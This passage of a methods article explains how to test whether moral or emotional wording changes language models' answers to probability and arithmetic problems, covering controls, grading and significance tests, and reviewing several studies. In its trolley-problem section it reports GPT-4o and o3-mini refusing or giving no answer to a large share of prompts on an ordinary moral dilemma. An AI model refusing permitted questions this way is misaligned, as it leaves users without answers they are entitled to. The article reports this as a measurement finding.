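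If the tester adds moral wording instead of replacing a word, the other version needs a *neutral added sentence*. For example, "The receptionist cheated on her taxes last year" could be paired with "The receptionist filed her taxes last year". The two sentences are nearly the same length, and neither has anything to do with Hercules. Comparing the first sentence with no added sentence would mix the effect of mentioning cheating with the effect of extra text.

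In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short positive, neutral or negative stories before moral dilemmas. A negative story might describe a foul smell, and a neutral one might describe getting ready for work. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from a duty, and they put the word "Later" between the story and the dilemma.

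In dilemmas with one clearly preferable action, negative stories lowered the probability of that action by up to 30 percentage points compared with no story, but by at most 9 points compared with a neutral story. So for the model with the 30-point drop, a neutral story alone lowered the probability by at least 21 points.

Leaving out the neutral story can also make the emotional effect look slightly too small, as it would have in a study by Shaw and colleagues. When models judged other people's behaviour, negative stories made Google's small Gemma model more likely to answer "wrong", by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 compared with a neutral one. These were moral judgements rather than probability problems, but the reason for including a neutral story is the same.

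### Checking that the meaning has survived

The tester should solve every version from scratch, because a small edit can reverse the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the Linda problem edited to do this. It adds the sentence "She is active in the feminist movement" to the description and asks whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second answer is now correct because the description states it. A grader using the original answer key would mark good reasoning as an error.

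Changes in meaning are easy to miss when the wording stays similar. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested 30 moral scenarios that were reworded slightly to change their meaning. In one, a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" instead does it "to shave him". In another, a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves instead pays them off before buying food for their children. The average human rating of the second act fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while an OpenAI model's rating barely changed, from 3.70 to 3.81.

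This is a good reason not to rely on a language model to certify that two versions mean the same thing. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check these points instead:

- Does anything in the story rule out one of the traits?
- Does "a bad dog" seem to mean "a bad, unkempt dog"?
- Apart from the trait itself, does a reader learn anything different from the two versions?

The tester should decide which versions to keep before looking at any model's answers. Otherwise it is tempting to find fault with the pairs that showed no effect. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) took this approach with pairs of prompts that differed only in a moral cue word. The researchers ran every candidate pair through the models, but annotators who had seen no model output chose which pairs would count, and nobody read the results until that list was final.

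### The word-replacement study

*Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) tested an early form of the code version. Its method, called "hashing", replaces words that might suggest a wrong answer with meaningless identifiers. The first edition had three experiments and 490 prompts, and a later revision added a fourth experiment. The models are now old, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

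The first experiment described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in a café. The models had to choose whether she was more likely to be "an artist" or "an artist who likes to read". The coded versions replaced "artist" with "b321" and "read" with "4l5i", and also used codes for suggestive parts of the description. One coded version included hints about how the codes might be related, for example that b321 was an occupation possibly linked to one of her traits, and another left the hints out.

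A validation prompt kept the ordinary wording and added only a neutral description, to test whether the extra text could explain an improvement. The table shows how often each model committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing the longer option.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
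| Codes with hints | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Codes without hints | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Validation prompt | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 (100%) |

Chadimová and colleagues report a larger improvement, from no correct answers with ordinary words to about a third with codes. Their figure is larger because they counted responses that declined to choose as wrong, and Gemini declined in 19 of its 20 responses to the original problem. Their error rate therefore falls from 100% to 65% or 68%, while the rate of actual conjunction errors falls to the same level from 76%. Even with codes, the models were correct less often than random guessing between the two options would be.

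The models also differed widely, which the totals don't show. GPT-4 was always right with hints and nearly always wrong without them, while Gemini was always wrong with hints and always right without them. Llama 2 chose the longer option every time. These results don't clearly show a general benefit from removing meaning.

The validation prompt produced no correct answers, so the neutral description alone doesn't account for the improvement. But the description did affect Gemini, which had almost always declined to answer the original problem. With the description added, it chose the longer, incorrect option in all ten runs.

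In another experiment, the researchers put the café problem in a table and gave it to five models. Correct answers rose from 11 of 50 with ordinary words to 32 of 50 with codes and no hints, but only to 14 of 50 with hints. The researchers also asked two models to find combinations of traits that recurred in a small table of animals. Of the 235 correct combinations, GPT-4o found 213 with real words and 225 with codes. Llama 3.1 improved from 194 to 230, but it also gave more incorrect ones.

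The added fourth experiment tested models that reason step by step before answering. On the original café problem, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was right in all ten runs and OpenAI's o3-mini in six, while the older Gemini and GPT-4 had never been right in twenty runs. With the problem in table form, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was again right every time, but o3-mini was right in only three of ten runs, compared with four for GPT-4o. Written reasoning probably helped, but these comparisons also involve different models, so switching the reasoning mode on and off in the same model is a cleaner test.

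This study shows that the content of words can affect conjunction errors, which fits token bias. But it can't identify a moral effect, because "artist" and "likes to read" aren't moral terms and the codes removed stereotypes, fit and ordinary meaning at once. The researchers also chose which words to hide after reading the models' wrong answers, so the method may work less well on words a tester picks in advance.

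A code can also make a problem harder for a model. *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether models understand grammatical constructions, reports that scores dropped markedly for every construction when invented words replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words. A model may fail on "a b321 dog" because of the code, so the sixteen prompts also include "deaf".

### Conjunction tests on newer models

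Recent models break the conjunction rule much less often. In English, *OptimismBench* (2026) found violation rates of 0% for Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 5% for Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. The highest rate in any of the ten languages tested was 15%, for Haiku in Chinese. If a model always solves the "bad" version, it cannot do better on the "deaf" version, so a tester may need harder problems or a more sensitive measure than which option the model chooses.

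Asking for numerical estimates is one way to get a more sensitive measure. For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote 20 new character sketches, each with a fitting statement and an unlikely one. Tomasz, for instance, hikes every weekend with a field guide and keeps a notebook of birds. GPT-6.1 gave a 2% chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

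The models estimated the probability that each statement was true, that both were true, and that at least one was true, either in four separate calls or all in one. Jhang subtracted the probability of the unlikely statement from the probability that both were true. The result should never be positive. For GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher with separate calls. All four effects were smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

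A higher difference can still satisfy the rule. For Sonnet 5.5 and the higher Flash setting, the average stayed below zero even with separate calls, as the rule requires. But averages can hide individual errors, and Jhang's test measured the size of the difference rather than how often models broke the rule. Jhang also cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%.

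For the dog problem, separate calls keep "a bad dog" from appearing next to "a bad and well-groomed dog", so the model has less reason to read the first phrase as "a bad, unkempt dog". However, random variation between calls can produce apparent violations. Either format is reasonable as long as the tester uses the same one for all the versions.

These studies measure how often models break the rule but don't compare a moral word with a neutral one. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) comes closer to moral content, though in a different kind of probability question. In a pilot study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose between the view that a man and a woman are equally likely to be a doctor and the view that the man is more likely. Each model endorsed equality in all 210 of its responses, compared with 93% of people in an earlier study. A norm of fairness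 may explain this, but testing this would require a matched question without such a norm, perhaps about city dwellers and villagers.

### Jev's reversal on an edited problem

In Imperatrice and colleagues' test, Jev answered the original conjunction task correctly in 500 of 500 responses and an edited version correctly in 0 of 500. Each version ran 250 times in each answer order, so answer order can't explain the reversal.

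The researchers describe their edits only in general terms and don't print the exact edited wording in their paper, but they have made their data and code public.

The result can't show which edit caused the failure or whether a moral word would have a similar effect. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't prove Jev had memorised the original. Five hundred repetitions give a very precise result, but only for one wording. The researchers also ran the two versions at different times, so they can't rule out a change in the service between them.

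*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) explains that Jev divides a total probability of 1 among the listed choices, even when several are correct. In the dog problem, both options are true if Hercules is both bad and well groomed. A system that divided the total in proportion to the earlier figures of 0.05 and 0.04 would return 56% and 44%, and neither is the probability that Hercules is bad.

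To find the cause of the reversal, a tester could start from the edited problem and restore one original detail at a time. If the name, biography, occupation and activist group had all changed, this would take four new versions. If one of them brought back the correct answer, the tester would know which detail to study. If none did, the tester would next restore the details in pairs, since two changes may cause a failure that neither causes alone.

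## Measuring the difference between versions

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a tester has to run both versions repeatedly and check whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. The calculations are short, and mistakes are easier to make earlier, by letting something other than the wording differ between the versions or by misjudging which answers are errors.

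### Running the versions

Each run should start a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The model version, temperature, reasoning mode, length limit and any standing instructions should stay the same. Half the runs should put the shorter option first. The tester should alternate between the two versions of the problem instead of finishing one before starting the other, in case the provider changes the service partway through.

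Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove random variation, because this changes what the test measures. Suppose a model that answers in a single token picks the correct option 60% of the time in the neutral version and 40% in the moral one. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely option, so the scores become 100% and 0%. If the rates were 95% and 55%, both scores would become 100% and the effect would disappear. When a provider reveals token probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which avoids sampling noise without changing the temperature.

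Reasoning mode can hide an effect too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained versions of a small model on medical advice containing different shares of subtly harmful advice. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, even a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. Moral wording might likewise change answers in only one mode, so the tester should report the two modes separately.

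Kaplan also runs a *null test*, which compares two batches of answers from the same unchanged model and should show no difference. For the dog problem, both batches are answers to the "deaf" version. The gap between them gives an idea of how much variation to expect when no word has changed.

### Four kinds of answer

The tester should count four kinds of answer separately. A correct answer picks "a bad dog", and a wrong one picks "a bad and well-groomed dog". A premise rejection disputes the story, whereas a refusal declines to help without discussing the problem. Suppose a model gives these answers in 100 runs of each version:

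| Answer | "Deaf" version | "Bad" version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 63 |
| Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Premise rejection | 0 | 28 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 |
| Score if everything else counts as an error | 90% | 63% |
| Score among runs that chose an option | 90% | 90% |

If a tester marks every answer as either right or wrong, the model scores 27 percentage points lower with the moral word. The score is lower because the model chose an answer less often in the "bad" version. It also made fewer wrong choices in that version, so the lower score doesn't show a failure of mathematics.

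The second score isn't conclusive either, because the model may have rejected the premise mainly in runs where it would have chosen wrongly. Its score would be 93% if it had chosen correctly in all 30 of the missing cases, and 63% if it had chosen wrongly in all of them. Readers can calculate this range from the four counts.

The final choice and the explanation should also be scored separately. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (2024) includes a reply that explains the conjunction fallacy but still ranks the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller. In one of the study's tests, Google's Gemini gave reasoning consistent with probability theory in 20.6% of cases but picked the correct option in 16.2%, because many of its answers were inconclusive.

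Before marking, the tester can replace "bad" and "deaf" with the same placeholder, so that the markers don't know which version they are reading. If a language model does the marking, the same model should mark every answer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result of a safety test.

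### One problem, many runs

Avena and colleagues ran each problem four times. Suppose a model solves the neutral version in all four runs and the moral version in two. Accuracy has halved, but only two of the eight answers were wrong. If the wording made no difference, those two errors would be equally likely to fall in any of the eight runs, and the chance that both would fall in the moral version is 4/8 × 3/7, or about 0.214. A two-sided test also counts the case where both errors fall in the neutral version, which doubles the probability to about 0.43.

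This calculation is *Fisher's exact test*, and 0.43 is its two-sided *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the wording has no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05.

Suppose the model solves the neutral version in 20 of 20 runs and the moral version in 14 of 20. If the wording made no difference, the chance that all six errors would fall in the moral version would be 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 × 15/35, or about 0.01, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.02. The drop in accuracy is smaller than in the previous example, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

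| Neutral version correct | Moral version correct | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.02 |
| 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.0004 |

With four runs of each version, nothing short of a complete reversal gets below 0.05.

The p-value doesn't give the size of the effect, so the tester also needs an interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the usual formula fails when a model gets everything right. Its error bars then have zero width, even though four correct answers out of four don't prove that the model never fails. The paper recommends the Wilson interval instead, which runs from 51% to 100% for four out of four. For the drop from 20 to 14, a related method gives an interval of about 8 to 52 percentage points, so the drop is probably real but could be small or very large.

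Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test overly cautious and prefer a Bayesian calculation. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the neutral version is easier is 92% after the four-run result and 99.6% after the twenty-run result. The 92%, which seems hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.43, depends on treating the two success rates as unrelated at the start. That is a generous assumption for two prompts that differ by one word, so I would treat the four-run result only as a reason to do more runs.

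The tester should also look at the two answer orders separately. If all six errors came from the ten runs with the longer option first, the versions would score 10 of 10 and 4 of 10 in that order, and there would be no difference in the other order. The effect would then depend on the combination of the word and the order.

### Many problems

However many times the tester runs the dog problem, the result applies only to that problem. A broader claim needs a set of problems, each with a moral and a neutral version. Suppose a model answers 200 such pairs, once per version:

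| | Moral version solved | Moral version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version solved | 150 | 12 |
| Neutral version failed | 4 | 34 |

The model solves 162 neutral versions and 154 moral ones, a gap of 4 percentage points. The exact form of *McNemar's test* checks this gap using only the 16 pairs in which the results differ, because a pair that the model solves in both versions, or fails in both, doesn't show which version is harder. The model solves only the neutral version in 12 of these pairs and only the moral version in 4. If the wording has no effect, each difference is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is 5,034/65,536, or about 0.08.

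The other 184 pairs still affect the size of the gap because they count toward the total. Eight extra failures make a gap of 4 percentage points in 200 pairs but only 0.4 points in 2,000.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact form too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version. It subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, here 0.028, which lowers the p-value to 0.049. Two standard methods therefore put this result on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold, so a tester who chooses between them after seeing the data is also choosing the conclusion. With either method, 16 disagreements are modest evidence, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points. The interval would have been twice as wide, from −4 to 12, if the tester had treated the two totals as coming from different problems.

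#### Why repeated runs are not extra problems

Running ten problems 20 times each produces 200 answers but still tests only ten problems. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the later runs added little information. Treating every run as a separate problem made the error bars about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

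The remedy is to average the runs within each problem and then compare the averages. Paraphrases of one problem should also be grouped, as Kaplan does by treating six paraphrases of a question as a single unit. In Zhou and colleagues' test, even unlimited runs of each problem would have narrowed the typical model's error bars by only 14%. That figure comes from coding problems at a low temperature, where answers vary less. Even so, once each problem has a few runs, a tester with a limited budget should usually write more problems rather than add more runs.

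In a 2026 report, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure accuracy on the benchmark's own questions very precisely. A study may therefore have good evidence that moral wording lowers accuracy on the ten problems it tested, but not that it lowers accuracy on probability problems in general.

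#### Testing many words

If a tester tries 20 moral words that have no effect, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Trying the same words on eight models takes 160 tests, which would produce about eight false alarms on average. If the tester publishes only the words that appeared to have an effect, these false alarms will look like real effects.

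The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 words, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the earlier result of 20 against 14 no longer passes. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, applies the same principle to rankings of six models on 1,497 shared questions, and argues that claims about such rankings need to account for the pairing and the number of comparisons.

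Trying several prompts or models and keeping the best result causes the same problem, even if the tester runs only one formal test at the end. In a study Messing cites, someone could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing the configuration to suit their purpose. Testers should list the words, prompts and models in advance and report every result.

### Lower accuracy or a shift in one direction

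A moral word can make a model less accurate without pushing its answers in one direction. Suppose a coin drawn at random from a drawer has a 24% chance of being two-headed after landing heads five times. A model always answers 24% when a stranger draws the coin, but when a cheat draws it, the model answers 14% half of the time and 34% the other half. Its accuracy falls from 100% to zero, but its average answer is still 24%. If it answered 34% every time a cheat drew the coin, its accuracy would fall just as far, but its average answer would also rise by 10 percentage points. Only this second pattern suggests that the word "cheat" made the model more suspicious of the man.

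A test that records only choices can miss changes in a model's probability estimates. For example, if the word "bad" raised a model's estimates from 5% to 8% for the shorter option and from 4% to 6% for the longer one, the model would still correctly choose the shorter option as more likely.

When models state probabilities, the tester should subtract the neutral answer from the moral one in each pair and average the differences with their signs. A positive difference should mean that the answer moved in the direction the hypothesis predicts. If a question asks for the chance that a suspect is *innocent*, suspicion lowers the answer, so the tester has to reverse the sign of that difference before averaging. The tester should separately report the average size of the errors, ignoring signs.

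More runs make the average steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' repeated judgements broke the rules of probability in systematic ways. If a model overestimates by 10 points in both versions, the moral word isn't the cause of the error.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that wording is harmless, because four runs per version will produce one in almost any circumstances. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend *equivalence testing* instead. The tester chooses a margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then calculates a 90% interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, any effect is probably too small to matter. The interval is 90% rather than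 95% because the method combines two tests at the 5% level, one for a harmful effect and one for a helpful one.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points in either direction. In a set of 50 pairs, the model solves four only in the neutral version and four only in the moral one. The gap is zero, but the 90% interval runs from about −9 to +9 points, so an effect larger than the margin remains possible. With 500 pairs and 40 disagreements in each direction, the gap is again zero, but the interval runs from about −3 to +3. This is within the margin, which supports a claim of no meaningful average effect. The interval for the earlier set of 200 pairs, about 0.7 to 7.3, doesn't support that claim because it extends past 5.

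Choosing the margin takes judgement. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect worth caring about, which may be one point for an examination board and ten for a casual chatbot user. Testers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because someone who has already seen an interval of −6 to +6 could pick a margin of 7 points just to conclude that the versions are equivalent.

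An average difference of zero can also hide effects that cancel out. In the set of 500 pairs, 80 answers changed between the versions. If about as many change when the tester runs the neutral version twice, the 80 are ordinary noise. If only 20 change, the wording is affecting individual problems, making some harder and others easier.

### The trolley-problem replication

A recent replication shows how much these choices can matter. It concerns moral dilemmas, which have no mathematically correct answer but pose the same measurement problems. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, saving the five means pushing someone off a bridge. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini favoured sacrificing one person far more often than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before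 answering. They asked whether smarter models were becoming more utilitarian, or more inclined to judge acts by their total consequences.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their prompts 1,000 times per dilemma on each of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o3. The original trolley prompt mentioned the problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. Himmelreich then ran variants 100 times each. One reversed the order of "yes" and "no", another described the scenario in full, and a third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem changed completely:

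| Answer from GPT-4o | Original | Reversed order | Full description | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| No | 17% | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| No clear answer | 48% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | 21% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

On the last two variants, all four models answered yes in 94% to 100% of runs, so the supposed difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared. GPT-4o-mini, another non-reasoning model, had answered yes in 99% of runs even with the original prompt.

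Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low score on the original prompt to refusals triggered by the request for advice. The refusals probably explain much of the low score, but not all of it. Only 14 of the 31 clear answers to the original prompt were yes, compared with all 100 when the prompt described the scenario. Unless the refusals mostly replaced yes answers, the wording also changed which answer the model favored.

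Even the refusal rate depended on how replies were classified. Many replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma without choosing. In the 1,000 original trolley runs, GPT-4o's refusal rate was 13.7% if such replies counted as unclear answers and 43.6% if they counted as refusals. The rates of yes and no answers were the same either way.

The footbridge results partly supported the original study. With a full description, o3-mini said yes in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, while neither non-reasoning model ever did. But o3-mini refused the original prompt in 86% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini said yes 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible. Putting "no" first in the answer order also raised o3's rate of "no" from 40% to 66%, mostly because it refused less often.

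As a control, Himmelreich reversed the meanings of the answers, so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. GPT-4o-mini still answered yes 91% of the time, which suggests that its near-unanimous support for pulling the lever was partly due to a tendency to answer yes.

Himmelreich did not register the study's methods in advance but recommends that others do so. The study also produced an accidental null test. On 5 March 2026, 30% of GPT-4o's answers to the original trolley prompt were yes. Nine days later, with the same prompt and listed model version, 14% were yes. Sampling noise alone would rarely produce so large a change. A tester who had run a neutral version on the first date and a moral version on the second could have reported a 16-point effect of moral wording even if the wording had no effect.

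## What emotional wording does to arithmetic problems

Arithmetic problems, unlike the trolley problem, have correct answers, and two research groups have used them to test whether emotional wording makes models less accurate. One group rewrote whole problems and found that nearly every model lost accuracy. The other added an emotional sentence to each problem and found hardly any loss. Neither group used a set of probability problems, so their results are only indirect evidence about puzzles like "The Dogs of Alice".

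### Rewriting the whole problem

Dokme, Reichman and Heck (*TEMPER*, 2026) rewrote 900 problems in six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They took 400 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, 300 from an easier arithmetic set called MultiArith, and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge.

In one GSM8K problem, Elvis drives west from home for 5 hours and then east for 8, at an average of 18 miles per hour, and the task is to find how far from home he ends up. He drives 90 miles west and 144 miles east, so the answer is 54 miles. In the disgust version, he drives west for "a disgusting 5 hours" and has to "slobber his way back east for another revolting 8 hours". Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, solved the original, a plain rewrite, and a longer rewrite padded with words such as "promptly" and "comfortable". For the disgust version,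 it answered 234, the total number of miles he drove.

The researchers made the rewrites in four steps:

1. They had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 10,000 other problems emotionally, and used the results to train five versions of a small Llama model. These "translators" could add an emotion to a problem or remove it.
2. A program checked that every number and every word such as "each", "twice" or "half" had survived.
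3. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, looked for changes in meaning, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. Emotional rewriting had altered the mathematics in about 1% of cases, and the researchers replaced those versions.
4. From the remaining candidates for each problem, they kept the one whose wording differed most from the original.

They then tested 18 models at temperature zero. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. "Neutralised" means a translator removed the emotion from the emotional version without seeing the original. "Paraphrase" means DeepSeek-V3 lengthened the original with unemotional filler.

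| Model | Original | Emotional | Neutralised | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.5% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 78.5% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.8% | 93.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| o3 | 97.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Average of 12 open-source models | 78.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
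| Average of 6 "frontier" models | 96.5% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 96.6% |

Dokme and colleagues summarise the losses as 2 to 10 percentage points, but some results fall outside that range. Llama 3.2 3B lost 11 points on MultiArith, GPT-5.4 lost only 0.3 on the science questions, and a few small models did slightly better on the emotional versions of MultiArith. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the open-source models' average loss on GSM8K from 5.1 points to 4.2, but made no real difference for the frontier models.

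Disgust lowered scores the most, by an average of 6.4 points across the three benchmarks, followed by fear at 5.2 points. Joy lowered them by only 1.9 points.

GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, is older than the GPT-6.1 in Jhang's conjunction experiment. GPT-5.4 lost 1.2 points on GSM8K, equivalent to about 29 of the 2,400 emotional versions, and Dokme and colleagues acknowledge that its losses are close to noise. The result is therefore much stronger for small models than for current ones.

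#### Undoing the damage

Models solved the original problem but failed the emotional version in 6,388 cases. They solved the neutralised version in 4,488 of these, or 70%.

Telling models to ignore the emotion worked less well than rewriting the problems in neutral language. Eight models received a standing instruction to focus on the mathematics and disregard emotional or dramatic language. The loss in accuracy shrank for two of them, including Mistral Small, where it fell from 2.3 points to 0.1. It barely changed for DeepSeek-V3 and grew for the other five, including Qwen-2.5-3B, where it rose from 2.4 points to 4.9. Neutral rewriting recovered at least 44% of the loss for all eight.

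### Adding one sentence

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the problem unchanged and added a sentence of five to eight words expressing the user's feelings, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" GPT-4o wrote the sentences. On GSM8K, the researchers placed them before, within or after the problem, and also tested a paraphrased version. The table averages the scores over six emotions.

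| Model | No emotion | Sentence before | Sentence within | Sentence after | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 90.5% |

Zhao and colleagues found that adding an emotional sentence lowered scores by at most one point on average, wherever it was placed. Paraphrasing lowered them by about three or four points.

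The other tests also found mostly small effects. On medical exam questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference. Sentences written by graduate students had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Accuracy varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which improved accuracy more reliably than using the same emotion for every question. An emotional sentence probably affects accuracy on some questions, even though it barely changes the average.

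### How both results can be true

Emotional rewording lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on GSM8K by similar amounts in both experiments. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points when Dokme and colleagues rewrote the problems, or by 4.3 with step-by-step reasoning, and by 3.6 points when Zhao and colleagues paraphrased them. It fell by only 0.1 points when Zhao and colleagues instead put an emotional sentence in front of the problem. For this model at least, the two experiments' results differ mostly because of how they added emotion.

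An added sentence leaves the problem's wording intact and expresses a feeling about the conversation, while the rewrites attach feelings to the people, objects and numbers in the story. Elvis's speed becomes "pathetic" and "measly", and a model has to pick out the 18 from among those words. Putting emotion close to the numbers doesn't seem to be enough to cause errors, since a sentence in the middle of the problem caused no more of them than one at the start.

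The larger loss from a full rewrite may occur because emotion does harm only when it runs through the story, or because rewriting itself does harm, with or without emotion. Zhao and colleagues' paraphrases can't settle this because they may be emotional too. The paper reports a separate paraphrase score for each emotion and never describes the paraphrases as neutral.

Their "surprise" paraphrases also look suspicious. All four models got their lowest scores on them, between 86% and 89%, whereas surprise was one of the mildest emotions in *TEMPER*. When different models fall to nearly the same level, faulty problems are a likely cause. Without the surprise set, paraphrasing lowered scores by roughly two to three points.

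Replacing "deaf" with "bad" in the dog problem changes the story itself, as a full rewrite does, but leaves the rest of the text the same, as an added sentence does. Neither experiment gives a good estimate of the effect of such a small change.

### Do the controls separate emotion from rewriting?

Dokme and colleagues argue that emotion is responsible for the drop in accuracy, because their unemotional paraphrases changed accuracy by only about one point on average, in no consistent direction. This is good evidence in the case of the frontier models, which lost 2.3 points on GSM8K with emotional rewriting and none with paraphrasing.

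The evidence that emotion itself lowers accuracy is weaker for the four largest open-source models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They lost about 3 points on GSM8K with emotional rewriting and 2.3 with the unemotional paraphrase, so most of their loss could have occurred without emotion. The gap was wider on the science questions, where they lost 4.8 points with emotional rewriting and 1.4 with the paraphrase.

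The paraphrases also changed the problems less than the emotional rewrites did, so they control for length better than for rewriting. The researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3 to keep the information in order and add bland filler. In one paraphrase, Elvis drives "steadily" west for "exactly" 5 hours, and the sentence is otherwise nearly the same as the original. The translators for the emotional versions could restructure sentences, and the researchers chose the most altered version that passed their checks.

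Other paraphrasing methods have lowered scores more without adding any emotion. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing ARC-Challenge questions lowered the scores of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B by 6 to 7 points, while the paraphrases in *TEMPER* lowered the scores of versions of the same two models by 0.5 and 2.5 points. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports average losses of 3.6 to 4.8 points, depending on the model family, for variants of GSM8K problems that keep the intended calculation and answer. These losses are about as large as many that Dokme and colleagues attribute to emotion.

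Stronger models may be less affected by rewording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that changes of format and wording in GSM8K problems mostly did not affect the stronger models it tested. However, *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a set of competition problems from 2026 lowered the accuracy of one recent model, K2-Horizon-375B, from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of its 7-billion-parameter version from 80% to 70%. On a set of 30 problems, these drops equal one and three problems, respectively.

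#### Archaic, bureaucratic and disgusting versions

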